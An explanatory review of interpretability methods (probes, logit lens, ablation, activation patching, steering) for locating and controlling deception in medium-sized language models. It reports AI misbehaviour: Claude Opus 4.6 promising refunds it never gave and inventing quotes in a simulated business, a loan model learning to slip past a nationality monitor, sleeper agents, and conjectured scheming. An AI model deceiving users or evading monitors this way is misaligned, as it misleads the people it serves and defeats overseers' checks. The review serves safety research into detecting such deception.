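# Does Locating Deception Inside a Medium-Sized Language Model Help Control It?

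## What does it mean to locate deception, and why might that help control it?

A language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text, one fragment at a time. In instructed deception, the plainest case of a model producing falsehoods, the prompt tells it to produce something false. For example, Dearnaley (2023), in *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit*, asked ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo to lie about where the Eiffel Tower is and got an answer that placed it in Antarctica. Uninstructed deception is misleading output that the situation rewards but nobody asked for. It worries safety researchers far more, since supervisors can't check a deceptive model simply by asking it questions.

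Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside these networks. One branch, localisation, tries to identify the parts of a network that a given behaviour depends on. In their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) expect that understanding a network's mechanisms would help people control its behaviour and monitor it once it is in use. For deception, the hope is that researchers can find where the network computes the lie and intervene there. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on what a "place" in a network is.

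### How a transformer produces the next token

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as two parts that work in turn.

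The attention part contains several attention heads. A head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. Its output at token $i$ is

$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at token $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ fix what the head copies and how it writes the result. So where a head looks and what it carries over are separate matters, and an experimenter can alter one without the other. The second part, the MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"), transforms the vector at one token without looking at any other token.

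Neither part overwrites its input. Each one reads the running vector, computes something, and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and after the last layer it is simply a sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{token}} + \sum (\text{head outputs}) + \sum (\text{MLP outputs})$$

A last step converts $x_{\text{final}}$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software then picks one, either the top scorer or a random draw that favours high scores, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The essay *a problem to solve before building a deception detector*, discussed below, considers how this machinery relates to words like "deceive". With the parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) fixed, the text so far completely determines the scores. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) makes this the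 starting point for any causal claim about deception. Whatever makes a lie score higher than the truth must therefore appear somewhere in the activations, the numbers that each part produces on the way. Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can also remove one component's contribution and run the later layers on what remains.

### Why a behaviour might depend on only some parts

There are many components to choose from. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of a widely used family of models, gives these dimensions (the totals follow by multiplication):

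| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Numbers in the residual stream, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| 70 billion | 80 | 64 | 5,120 | 8,192 |
| 405 billion | 126 | 128 | 16,128 | 16,384 |

Each head works in a small slice of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that two heads can write to entirely separate slices and never interact. The design does not require every component to take part in every behaviour, though training may or may not produce a division of labour.

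There is decent evidence that locating an ability inside a model helps control it, at least when the ability is broad. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they ranked the neurons (units inside the MLP layers) by estimated importance. They then took the top 0.1%, about 2,300 neurons in a model with the dimensions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and replaced their activations with those from a variant of the problem that has a different answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

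The social result is the closest to deception and the weakest of the four. Disrupting social-reasoning neurons reduced performance by 7.9% within the domain and 2.0% outside it. Two tasks from the same domain shared only 12.9% of their top neurons on average, so finding the important neurons for one task does not identify those for another.

*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) looked for the attention heads involved in lying. It set the output of each of the 64 heads in two layers to zero, one at a time, and measured how much lying dropped over 50 prompts. Zeroing a very few heads reduced lying a lot, while zeroing most of them had little effect.

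### What "medium-sized" means

Here, "medium-sized" means roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters. The term has no official meaning, and authors tend to use it for whatever lies between their smallest and largest models. *Modelling and Classifying the Components of a Literature Review* (2025) applies it to models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) to those with 8 to 30 billion, and *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) to those with about 30 to 120 billion.

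All of these are small compared with the biggest systems. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 times the top of the working range. The Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) described it as the largest open model at the time. Outsiders can therefore download very large models, but experimenting on them is harder. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) used medium-sized models because they run quickly on specialised equipment, or slowly on a standard personal computer. The same reason applies to interpretability research, where localisation requires many runs. For example, testing every attention head of a 70-billion-parameter Llama separately on 50 prompts takes 256,000 runs.

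Popularity also helps, since many groups can repeat an experiment on identical weights. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open models, counts 152.4 million downloads of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model and 21.6 million of the 70-billion-parameter one. A model can also be too weak to be worth studying, because one that can't lie competently probably has little internal mechanism for lying to find. When Han and colleagues tested the much older GPT-2, which did no better than chance on their reasoning tasks, they found the split between language and everything else but no finer division among kinds of reasoning.

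### Observed, trained in, or conjectured

Researchers use the word "deception" for cases with very different standing.

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) cites misbehaviour observed in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which promised refunds it did not give and made up quotes from competitors while running a simulated vending business in Vending-Bench. Such an observation establishes what the model wrote, but not why. Shkolnikov shows that output can look deceptive without any deceptive mechanism behind it, so the field needs separate tests for real deception. Outside researchers can't look for the mechanism in Opus 4.6 because its weights are private.

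Researchers plant other misbehaviour on purpose, and call the resulting model a model organism, by analogy with the laboratory mouse. Shkolnikov gives two examples. For AuditBench, researchers used synthetic examples to fine-tune hidden behaviours into models. In the "sleeper agent" experiments, researchers trained deceptive behaviour into models and checked whether it survived later safety training. Experimenters who use a model organism know in advance what they should find. However, the model may not resemble natural cases inside, a concern that ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) discuss in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue among interpretability researchers and sceptics. One participant, Buck, argued that if the team building the model organism may use only simple training methods, the planted behaviour may be much easier to find than a natural one, but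 that if the team may use any method, it can design the behaviour to defeat the tools, including tools that would have caught natural misbehaviour.

A model might also pursue its own long-term plan and behave well only while it is being observed. Researchers call this conjectured behaviour scheming or deceptive alignment. It motivates much of the work, but it is the hardest case to study by localisation because an experiment needs a model that behaves this way.

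### The argument, premise by premise

The claim that location helps control is really a chain of six claims.

1. There is a deceptive computation to find. Something inside the network produces the misleading output, and it differs from ordinary error.
2. That computation occupies a small part of the network.
3. Available methods find that part.
4. Acting there changes the behaviour without broad damage to the model's other abilities.
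5. This works better than acting without the location, for instance by rewriting the prompt or retraining the whole model.
6. It holds in cases nobody tested.

*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* argues that "deceiving" belongs to the vocabulary of beliefs and intentions, while a network consists of algorithms, and that nobody has shown how the two correspond in general. Sometimes the match is simple. For example, researchers have found a "refusal direction", a single vector in activation space that reliably triggers a refusal to answer. But a chess program that searches through possible moves can reasonably be said to know that one move is better than another, even though no variable holds that knowledge before the search has run. The knowledge lies in the whole process. Deception could be a single direction, like refusal, or lie in a whole process, like the chess program's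 knowledge. It could also exist in several redundant copies, or break down into simpler states that the model uses for other things.

A commenter on the essay objected that partial answers still have value, since even learning that one half of the network implements the behaviour is better than knowing nothing. That seems right for understanding deception, but such an answer is less useful for controlling it. The larger the region, the more of the model's other abilities depend on it, which makes premise 4 harder to satisfy. In the 2023 dialogue, Nanda expected deception to split into many small features that blend into the model's general handling of social situations. If he is right, removing deception would also damage the model's understanding of what people think and want.

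Premise 3 depends on the search techniques, such as swapping activations between an honest and a deceptive run. Premise 4 may not hold even when the region is tiny. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons and single attention heads respond to several unrelated kinds of input, so removing one that contributes to lying also removes its other functions.

Premise 5 is the easiest to overlook. Intervening at a carefully located head may reduce lying, but so may a sentence in the prompt asking for honesty. In the dialogue, ryan_greenblatt argued that researchers should seriously compare interpretability with simpler methods before crediting it with a result. Premise 6 matters because the first five could all hold for lies about capital cities and still tell us little about a model that misleads its user to win a negotiation. The dialogue includes a similar worry, that scheming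 could be in the components of a network that an analysis leaves unexplained.

### The proposal that models reuse deceit learned from people

*Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* presents an argument that would make premises 1 to 3 considerably more plausible. The argument depends on how developers make a model. They first pre-train a base model on huge amounts of varied data, then refine it in post-training, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

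Human writing is full of lies, so a base model that predicts it well must be able to imitate liars. This requires mechanisms for keeping a lie plausible, consistent, and separate from the facts. If the rewards in post-training are slightly off because raters give somewhat higher marks to answers that flatter them, training might produce a policy of seeming honest while flattering. Dearnaley argues that such a policy would almost certainly use the model's existing mechanisms for deceit, because training would take longer to reach the same reward by building new ones from scratch.

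If so, researchers know where to look before anything goes wrong. They can give the base model prompts that people might plausibly continue either honestly or deceitfully, then find the components that are active in the deceitful continuations and inactive in the honest ones. They don't need to understand these components fully, only to recognise when they are active. During post-training, they can save snapshots often and measure how active the components are in each one on a large set of test questions. If training is producing an honest assistant, this activity should fall, except where the task calls for it, as when a user asks for a story about a con man. If it rises, something in training has probably led the model to use them.

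The base model is a good place to search for the machinery of deception because training has not yet given it a reason or a chance to hide anything. To escape detection, a model that became deceptive later would have to copy that machinery elsewhere and restore the original to the state honest training would have left it in, all between two snapshots.

A deceptive model may not use the machinery it already has for modelling human liars. Dearnaley raised this objection himself, in a comment under the dialogue by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues. Training might instead produce a separate mechanism or take over a spare copy of the existing one, and there would then be no clear way to trigger the mechanism in order to find it. He thinks a separate mechanism is unlikely to last, because training penalises it until it works reliably, and its deceptive half should decay if it never runs during training.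 He also proposed inspecting many snapshots of the model for copies, which he admitted would be very laborious, and building a small, harmless model with an incentive to repurpose the machinery, to see whether it does.

In 2023, this reasoning had not been tested. The best test since then is *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), which covers a related behaviour: models abandoning a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, resetting eight attention heads to their values without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of these switches, while resetting random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. The heads were already there in the base models. Fine-tuning a base model on about 200 generic assistant examples, none containing a hint, was enough to bring out the behaviour in chat format. The final reinforcement learning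 stage strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. Post-training seems to have changed when and how strongly the models used an existing mechanism.

This is what the reuse argument predicts, though giving in to a hint is not the same as lying, and the same heads played only a modest role when the questions weren't multiple choice. It also complicates the alarm, because Dearnaley takes rising use of the deceit machinery as strong evidence that a policy of feigned honesty has formed. In the experiments of Gupta and colleagues, bland training data led the model to use the heads without requiring such a policy, so a rise might have a much more ordinary cause than scheming.

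Two further findings bear on whether a location found in the base model stays valid after fine-tuning. *Representational Inertia* (2026) fed base-model activations into the later layers of fine-tuned models, which then behaved like the base model; one safety-tuned model complied with a harmful request. The base model's mechanisms apparently still work after fine-tuning. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used sparse autoencoders trained before fine-tuning, which re-express activations as a long list of mostly inactive features. Fine-tuning barely changed the raw activations but substantially altered the features. A detector built on the base model might therefore be applied at the right location and still give wrong readings.

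### Reading a place and changing it

Dearnaley proposes using the location of deception only to detect it. If deception is found, he advises abandoning the training run and starting again. He warns that editing the model in response risks training it to deceive in ways that are harder to recognise.

The two operations are easy to tell apart on paper. The usual reading tool is a probe, a simple classifier that computes a score from an activation vector $x$:

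$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

The vector $w$ and the number $b$ come from training on labelled examples, say of lies and honest answers. The probe leaves $x$ alone, and the model writes exactly what it would have written anyway. One common way of changing a place is steering, which replaces the vector:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

Here $d$ is a chosen direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Every later layer runs on $x'$. Another way to intervene is ablation, which removes a component's contribution.

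Detecting deception with a probe doesn't guarantee that steering can control it. Information that one layer adds to the residual stream stays there until another layer removes it, whether or not anything later uses it. A probe needs only that the information be present, while steering works only if later layers respond to that direction in a way that affects the answer. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes pick up correlations, which need not be causes. Gupta and colleagues found that some attention heads attended strongly to the letter of the hinted option, but a head might do so because the model was already about to choose that letter. They therefore treated the attention patterns as descriptive and based their causal claims on interventions.

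A probe that caught every lie would therefore give Dearnaley the alarm he wanted, but supporting Premise 4 would still require an experiment in which changing the model's activations stops it from lying.

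## How do researchers find where a behaviour is computed?

Most methods for locating a behaviour compare two runs of the same model, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. For lying, the model could give a false answer in one run and a true answer to the same question in the other. According to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), reading the activations shows what the model represents, while changing them shows what it uses. Reading takes much less compute, because a single run yields the activations of every layer at every token.

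### Probes at every layer

To locate a property with probes, researchers run the model on many labelled examples, save the activations, and train a separate probe for each layer. They then plot the probes' accuracy on new examples against depth. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) probed individual attention heads rather than whole layers in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Each probe used the 128 numbers that one head produced at the last token to classify a statement as true or false.

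Suppose a probe's accuracy stays near 50% for ten layers and reaches 95% at layer 15. The information is readable by layer 15, and later layers may only carry it forward, so the layer where accuracy rises is the most useful one to study.

High accuracy can also be an artefact of the probe. The 8-billion-parameter Llama has 4,096 numbers per token, so a linear probe trained on 400 statements can almost always fit any labels, even random ones. Testing on new examples removes the crudest form of this problem, but *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which probes extracted significant information even from random features. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes training the same kind of probe on a control task, whose random labels it can learn only by memorising. A useful probe is selective, meaning that it is accurate on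 the real task and poor on the control task.

Probes for lying need a further control, because honest and lying prompts usually differ in wording. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions, compares the probes with the strongest classifier that can use only surface differences between the two sets. For lying, that would be a classifier given only the text. If it does as well as the probe, the probe may just be detecting the word "lie" in the instructions. A failed probe is also weak evidence, because it shows only that the property isn't linearly readable at that point in the network.

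Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and catalogued many kinds of information present in activations. They caution that researchers must still consider carefully what the presence of this information shows.

### The logit lens

Researchers call the token scores from a transformer's last step logits. The logit lens applies that step early, to the vector $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$:

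$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\, W_U$$

LayerNorm rescales the vector to a standard size, and the matrix $W_U$ turns it into logits. This gives a ranked list of the tokens the model would predict at each layer and position if the remaining layers added nothing. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the layer 20 list for the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower has "France" first and "Paris" third. A researcher studying lies would look for the layer where the false answer overtakes the true one.

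The method works better on some models than on others. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in two models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token at more than half the layers was often just the input token repeated. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the lens systematically favoured some words over others, by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of a 160-million-parameter model and its 12-billion-parameter relative differed by 0.0068 bits. Their correction, the tuned lens, first passes the vector through a learned transformation:

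$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

They train $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ so that the output matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This greatly reduces the bias.

Both lenses only read the model's activations. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token. The logit lens works best when the next token is predictable, so it suits a lie about a capital city much better than an evasive paragraph.

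### Ablation

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes several versions of ablation. Zero ablation replaces an activation with zeros, mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset, and resample ablation replaces it with the activation from a different prompt.

*Can LLMs Lie?* used zero ablation, with a search rule that is easy to state. Among all components $u$, choose the one whose removal makes a truthful answer most likely, averaged over prompts $x$ that normally produce lies:

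$$\hat{u} = \arg\max_u \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,p(\text{truth} \mid a_u = 0,\; x)\,\big]$$

The same study also cut individual attention links, for example from the word used to request a lie to the tokens just before the answer. This tests one route for information while leaving the rest of the head's computation intact.

If ablating a component makes the lie disappear, then the lie depended on something that component did on the prompts tested, but ablation doesn't show what. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the activations for "The Colosseum is in" carry many facts at once, such as that the text is English, that it is about a landmark, and that it states a location. Removing a component removes whatever it contributed to any of these.

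Zero is also an arbitrary value. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, warns that zero ablation by design puts the model in a state outside its normal range, and recommends it for cases where researchers have no matching pair of runs. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, show how this can mislead. Before its last step, the network divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Zeroing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the network divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything else. When they zeroed a head in the last attention layer of a small model, where only this rescaling could respond, the score of the correct token sometimes went up, although the head had been supporting that token.

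### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with one that the model really produced in a comparable situation. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the honest prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the lying prompt and record the answer.
3. Run it on the lying prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its counterpart from the honest run. All later layers then work with the replacement.

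To measure the effect, researchers need a score. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference, here the logit of the true answer minus the logit of the false one. A positive score means that the model favours the truth. Recovery expresses the result as a share of the gap between the two original runs:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched score} - \text{lying score}}{\text{honest score} - \text{lying score}}$$

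Suppose a hypothetical model scores +3 in the honest run and −3 in the lying run. Patching one head raises the lying run's score to +1.5, so the model now ranks the true answer above the false one. Recovery is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75. This head therefore appears to be responsible for the lie.

Now suppose that she sets the same head to zero instead. The logit difference is roughly a sum of contributions, and say this head contributes +2.25 in the honest run and −2.25 in the lying run. Patching replaces the −2.25 with +2.25, a change of 4.5. Zeroing only removes the −2.25, which leaves the logit difference at −0.75, so the model still lies. If a later head then restores 70% of the contribution that zeroing removed, the logit difference drops back to about −2.3.

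| Run | Head's contribution | Score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, untouched | +2.25 | +3 | 1 |
| Lying, untouched | −2.25 | −3 | 0 |
| Lying, head patched from the honest run | +2.25 | +1.5 | 0.75 |
| Lying, head set to zero, nothing else reacts | 0 | −0.75 | 0.38 |
| Lying, head set to zero, a later head compensates | 0 | −2.33 | 0.11 |

A researcher who ran only the last experiment would conclude that the head hardly matters. One who counted only right and wrong answers would find no effect from either ablation, because the score never crosses zero. All of these results are correct. Removing the head doesn't stop the model from lying, but replacing the head's output with its output from an honest run does.

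### Sufficient, necessary, and replaceable

Denoising patches an honest activation into the lying run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore honesty. Noising patches a lying activation into the honest run to test whether the activation it replaces was necessary to keep the model honest. Heimersheim and Nanda, who use these terms, stress that neither result implies the other.

Their argument uses two imaginary components, A and B, that feed a third. Suppose the model answers honestly only if both A and B are in their honest state. Patching either one alone into the lying run does nothing, because the other is still in its lying state, so a researcher would wrongly dismiss both. The reverse experiment reveals both, since disturbing either one in the honest run breaks honesty. Now suppose either one is enough. Patching A alone restores honesty, while disturbing A alone has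 no effect because B still keeps the model honest. So a study that patches in only one direction will tend to miss one of these two arrangements.

Campbell and colleagues first patched all the heads in five layers at once, to check that the group was sufficient to restore honesty. They then repeated the patching with one head left out each time, to see which heads were needed. This narrowed the set from 320 heads to 46.

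Real networks contain spare parts, some of which become active only after damage. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), they disabled one attention layer while a model recalled a fact, and another attention layer increased its contribution. They then asked whether the layer responsible for the answer is the one that normally contributes to it or the one that can take over.

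Rushing and Nanda measured this compensation, which they call self-repair, for individual heads on ordinary text:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

A head's direct effect is what it adds to the logit of the correct token. If a head adds 0.5, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, other parts of the network have made up the remaining 0.3. Researchers have found this compensation, called self-repair, in several model families and sizes. It was usually incomplete, so important heads often still showed up in ablation tests. The amount of self-repair for a single head varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Rescaling accounted for perhaps 30% of self-repair. Another part came from a few MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components write and behave differently when there is less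 to cancel.

Compensation matters for control as well as measurement, because switching off a "lying head" in a working model may barely reduce the lying.

### What a patching result can hide

Patching finds only components that process what differs between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" reveals components that track the person, but misses those that determine that the answer should be a country. With one prompt that asks for the truth and one that asks for a lie, patching will find components that carry the instruction. It may miss those that retrieve the true answer, even if the model needs that answer to avoid giving it.

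A high recovery also doesn't mean that the patched component computed the behaviour. An activation from layer 30 of the honest run depends on the 29 layers before it, so patching it may restore honesty only because it carries a decision computed much earlier. To find where the decision first appears, researchers have to sweep across layers and positions. They can also use path patching, which changes what one component passes to one other component and leaves its other connections unchanged.

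The choice of score also affects the result. Probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold, so adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) adds that probability can fail to reveal components that suppress the correct answer. The logit difference avoids these problems, but a patch that merely damages the model moves this score towards zero, because it makes the two answers closer to equally likely. In the invented example, a score of zero is a recovery of 0.5, which looks like a substantial success. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer's logit separately, to see whether the true answer's logit rose or only the false answer's fell.

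### Attribution patching

Exhaustive patching is often unaffordable. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and each one needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects together:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (h_{\text{honest}} - h_{\text{lying}}) \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{score}}{\partial h}\bigg|_{h = h_{\text{lying}}}$$

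The first factor is how far patching would move the activation. The second is the gradient, which is how fast the score changes as the activation starts to move. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass (the calculation that computes gradients during training) give an estimate for every component.

The formula assumes that the score keeps changing at its initial rate, but often it doesn't. For example, the head that raised the score by 4.5 might have honest and lying activations 3 units apart, with the score initially rising by 0.2 per unit. The formula would then estimate a rise of only 0.6, and the head would drop far down the ranking. Kramár and colleagues identify two common causes of such errors. Attention may be saturated, so that a small change has almost no effect but a large one has a big effect. Or a component may influence the answer by two routes that nearly cancel, so that a small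 error in estimating one route is large relative to the total.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares attribution patching's estimates with real patching in models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five attention heads with the largest true effects, the average error in Llama 3.1 8B was about 20% of the full range of effects on two tasks and 53% on factual recall. In Gemma 2 9B, the error on factual recall was 61%. A second-order correction, which also accounts for how the gradient changes, cut Llama's error on one of the first two tasks to 3.5%, but only reduced its error on factual recall to 49%. The large errors on factual recall are discouraging for research on lying, which often uses this kind of question.

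The errors can change which components a study reports. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the estimate, so anyone who followed up only the top 20 would have missed it. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimate as a first screen, then patching the top candidates to measure their true effects. Patching removes false positives but can't recover components that the screen ranked too low, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to bound how large a missed effect could be.

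### Directions

A behaviour may depend on a pattern spread across a layer, with no single head or neuron in charge. To look for one, researchers collect activations $h$ from many honest and many lying runs at the same layer and subtract the averages:

$$v = \text{mean}(h_{\text{honest}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{lying}})$$

Random variation between prompts tends to average out, leaving the consistent differences between the two sets. *Can LLMs Lie?* refined this method by taking the difference within each of 200 pairs of prompts and extracting the main direction those differences had in common.

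Researchers can use $v$ as a probe by measuring how far a new activation points along it. They can also steer the model by replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$. With $v$ defined this way, a positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards honesty and a negative one towards lying. Successful steering doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction to decide whether to lie, since a strong enough push may change behaviour even at a point where the model doesn't make that decision.

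The average difference also contains everything else that separates the two sets, so if the lying prompts are longer, ruder or more theatrical, the direction will reflect that too. The value of $\alpha$ must be tuned so that it is large enough to have an effect but not so large that the model produces nonsense.

### Four meanings of "where"

Ablation and patching usually locate a behaviour by component, such as a head or an MLP layer, while averaging locates it by direction. A full answer normally includes a token position as well, because the same head runs at every token and may matter at only a few. Campbell and colleagues patched the last 25 positions of the prompt. *Can LLMs Lie?* concentrated on the formatting tokens that a chat model processes between the question and its reply.

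Models that write out their reasoning before answering add a fourth kind of location, the moment when the text turns towards deception. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, find it by resampling. They keep the first $k$ sentences of the reasoning, let the model continue from there 50 times, and count how many continuations end in deception:

$$\hat{p}(k) = \frac{\text{deceptive continuations from sentence } k}{50}$$

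If the rate rises by more than 0.3 from one sentence to the next, they call the later sentence a commitment juncture. With 50 samples per rate, the difference between two rates has a standard error of at most about 0.1, so chance alone would rarely produce such a jump. Human raters largely agreed with the results. When they saw the reasoning only up to the sentence before the juncture, the majority predicted deception in 26% of cases. When they also saw the juncture, this rose to 79%. But many deceptive traces have no commitment juncture. Across four models, the share with one ranged from 16% to 58%.

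This method needs no access to activations. In interpretability, it is mainly useful for identifying which sentence to examine. It also helps when nobody has instructed the model to lie, so there is no pair of honest and lying prompts to patch between. Merrill and Srivastava instead patch between an honest and a deceptive continuation of the same reasoning, which they get from resampling.

### Controls

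Any large enough disturbance changes a model's output, and a search through thousands of components will always turn up some that look important by chance. A convincing study therefore needs several comparisons.

- **Random components of equal number.** Merrill and Srivastava compared their chosen heads with random sets of the same size, including sets drawn from the same layers. Disturbing random heads typically made the deceptive sentence less than 15% less likely, but in one model the figure was about 27%. Without that baseline, a reduction of 27% could have passed for a discovery.
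- **The wrong replacement.** They also patched the chosen heads with activations from unrelated deceptive texts. If that had worked as well as honest activations, the effect would have come from disruption and not from anything honest in the replacement. For steering, the equivalent is a shuffled or random direction of the same length.
- **Held-out prompts.** Campbell and colleagues chose their heads using 50 scientific statements and one pair of prompts, then tested them on other prompts and five other topics. Merrill and Srivastava chose theirs on a bluffing card game and fixed the set before trying it on four different settings, such as selling a used car.
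- **General ability.** A model that can no longer form a sentence has also stopped lying. Researchers should test the altered model on unrelated tasks and read what it writes. *Can LLMs Lie?* shows why the second check matters. Its "liar score" gives 9 points for a convincing lie, 3 for gibberish and 0 for the truth, so an intervention that reduced the model to babbling would cut the score by two thirds. The study separately checked that its model had gone back to telling the truth.

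## How can deception be told apart from error, role-play and conjecture?

Researchers must label runs as honest or deceptive before they can compare them. This is hard because the label depends on what the model believed and why it answered as it did, neither of which is visible in the text. If half of the "deceptive" runs are mistakes, the average difference between the two sets will partly reflect ignorance. A patch that removes the falsehoods may then work by supplying a missing fact, without making the model more honest.

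### Sorting the cases

The same output can have different causes. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, imagine a model that tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack good information and produce a plausible sentence. It may have evidence against the claim but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have a goal, such as keeping the user engaged, that is easier to achieve if the user believes in the supplement.

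A model lies when it states something it believes to be false. If it says something false without believing it to be false, the statement is an error, or a hallucination if the model made up the details, such as a citation to a paper that doesn't exist. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. In role-play, the model speaks for a character, so a false line need not be an attempt to fool the actual reader.

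To define "believes", Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as having that belief. This definition requires no view about consciousness.

| Case | Does the model believe what it states? | Does it choose the statement for its effect on someone's beliefs? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
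| Error or hallucination | Yes, or it has no settled belief | No | An invented citation |
| Trained reflex | Unclear | No | A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice |
| Role-play | Often no, but it may not be asserting anything | Not the real reader's beliefs | A spy in a story denies a break-in |
| Lie | No | Possibly | Denying an entry in a log that the model has just read |
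| Strategic deception | Usually no | Yes, to bring about some outcome | A bluff at poker |

Lying and strategic deception overlap, but a model can lie with no further aim, and it can deceive strategically using only true statements, by choosing which facts to mention. Researchers have few labelled examples of this second kind. Of the 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed, all test for made-up content, 18% test for omissions, and only three touch on true but misleading statements. Shi and colleagues also use "deception" more broadly than Smith and colleagues do, to cover any output that systematically misleads, including hallucinations. Whether the prompt asked for the falsehood is a separate question, so instructed deception may involve lying without any strategy.

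It is especially hard to tell a reflex from a strategy. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. It may intend to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. One test is whether it gives up when the owner is plainly sceptical. The same doubt arises for a model that was trained to assess loan applications and rewarded for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. Smith and colleagues suspect a reflex because the training task was so narrow, but they say further investigation is needed to tell.

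### A coin that deceives a quarter of the time

Shkolnikov, whose framework for causal claims about deception came up earlier, starts from a system with no beliefs at all. It prints two sentences, one announcing whether it will trade on insider information and the other whether it will admit this to the user. A fair coin decides each. The combination "will trade, will not admit it" looks deceptive, and it comes up with probability

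$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

Biased coins can make trading without admitting it much more common. If the first coin lands on "trade" 90% of the time and the second on "not admit" 80% of the time, both happen together 72% of the time. There is still no deceptive mechanism, because the second coin has the same odds whether or not there is anything to hide.

A researcher who looked inside this system would find two coins and no connection between them. Shkolnikov holds that deceit requires an intent to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective, though the objective may come from outside the system. The practical question is therefore whether concealment depends on what it would achieve.

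### Four ways to mislabel a run

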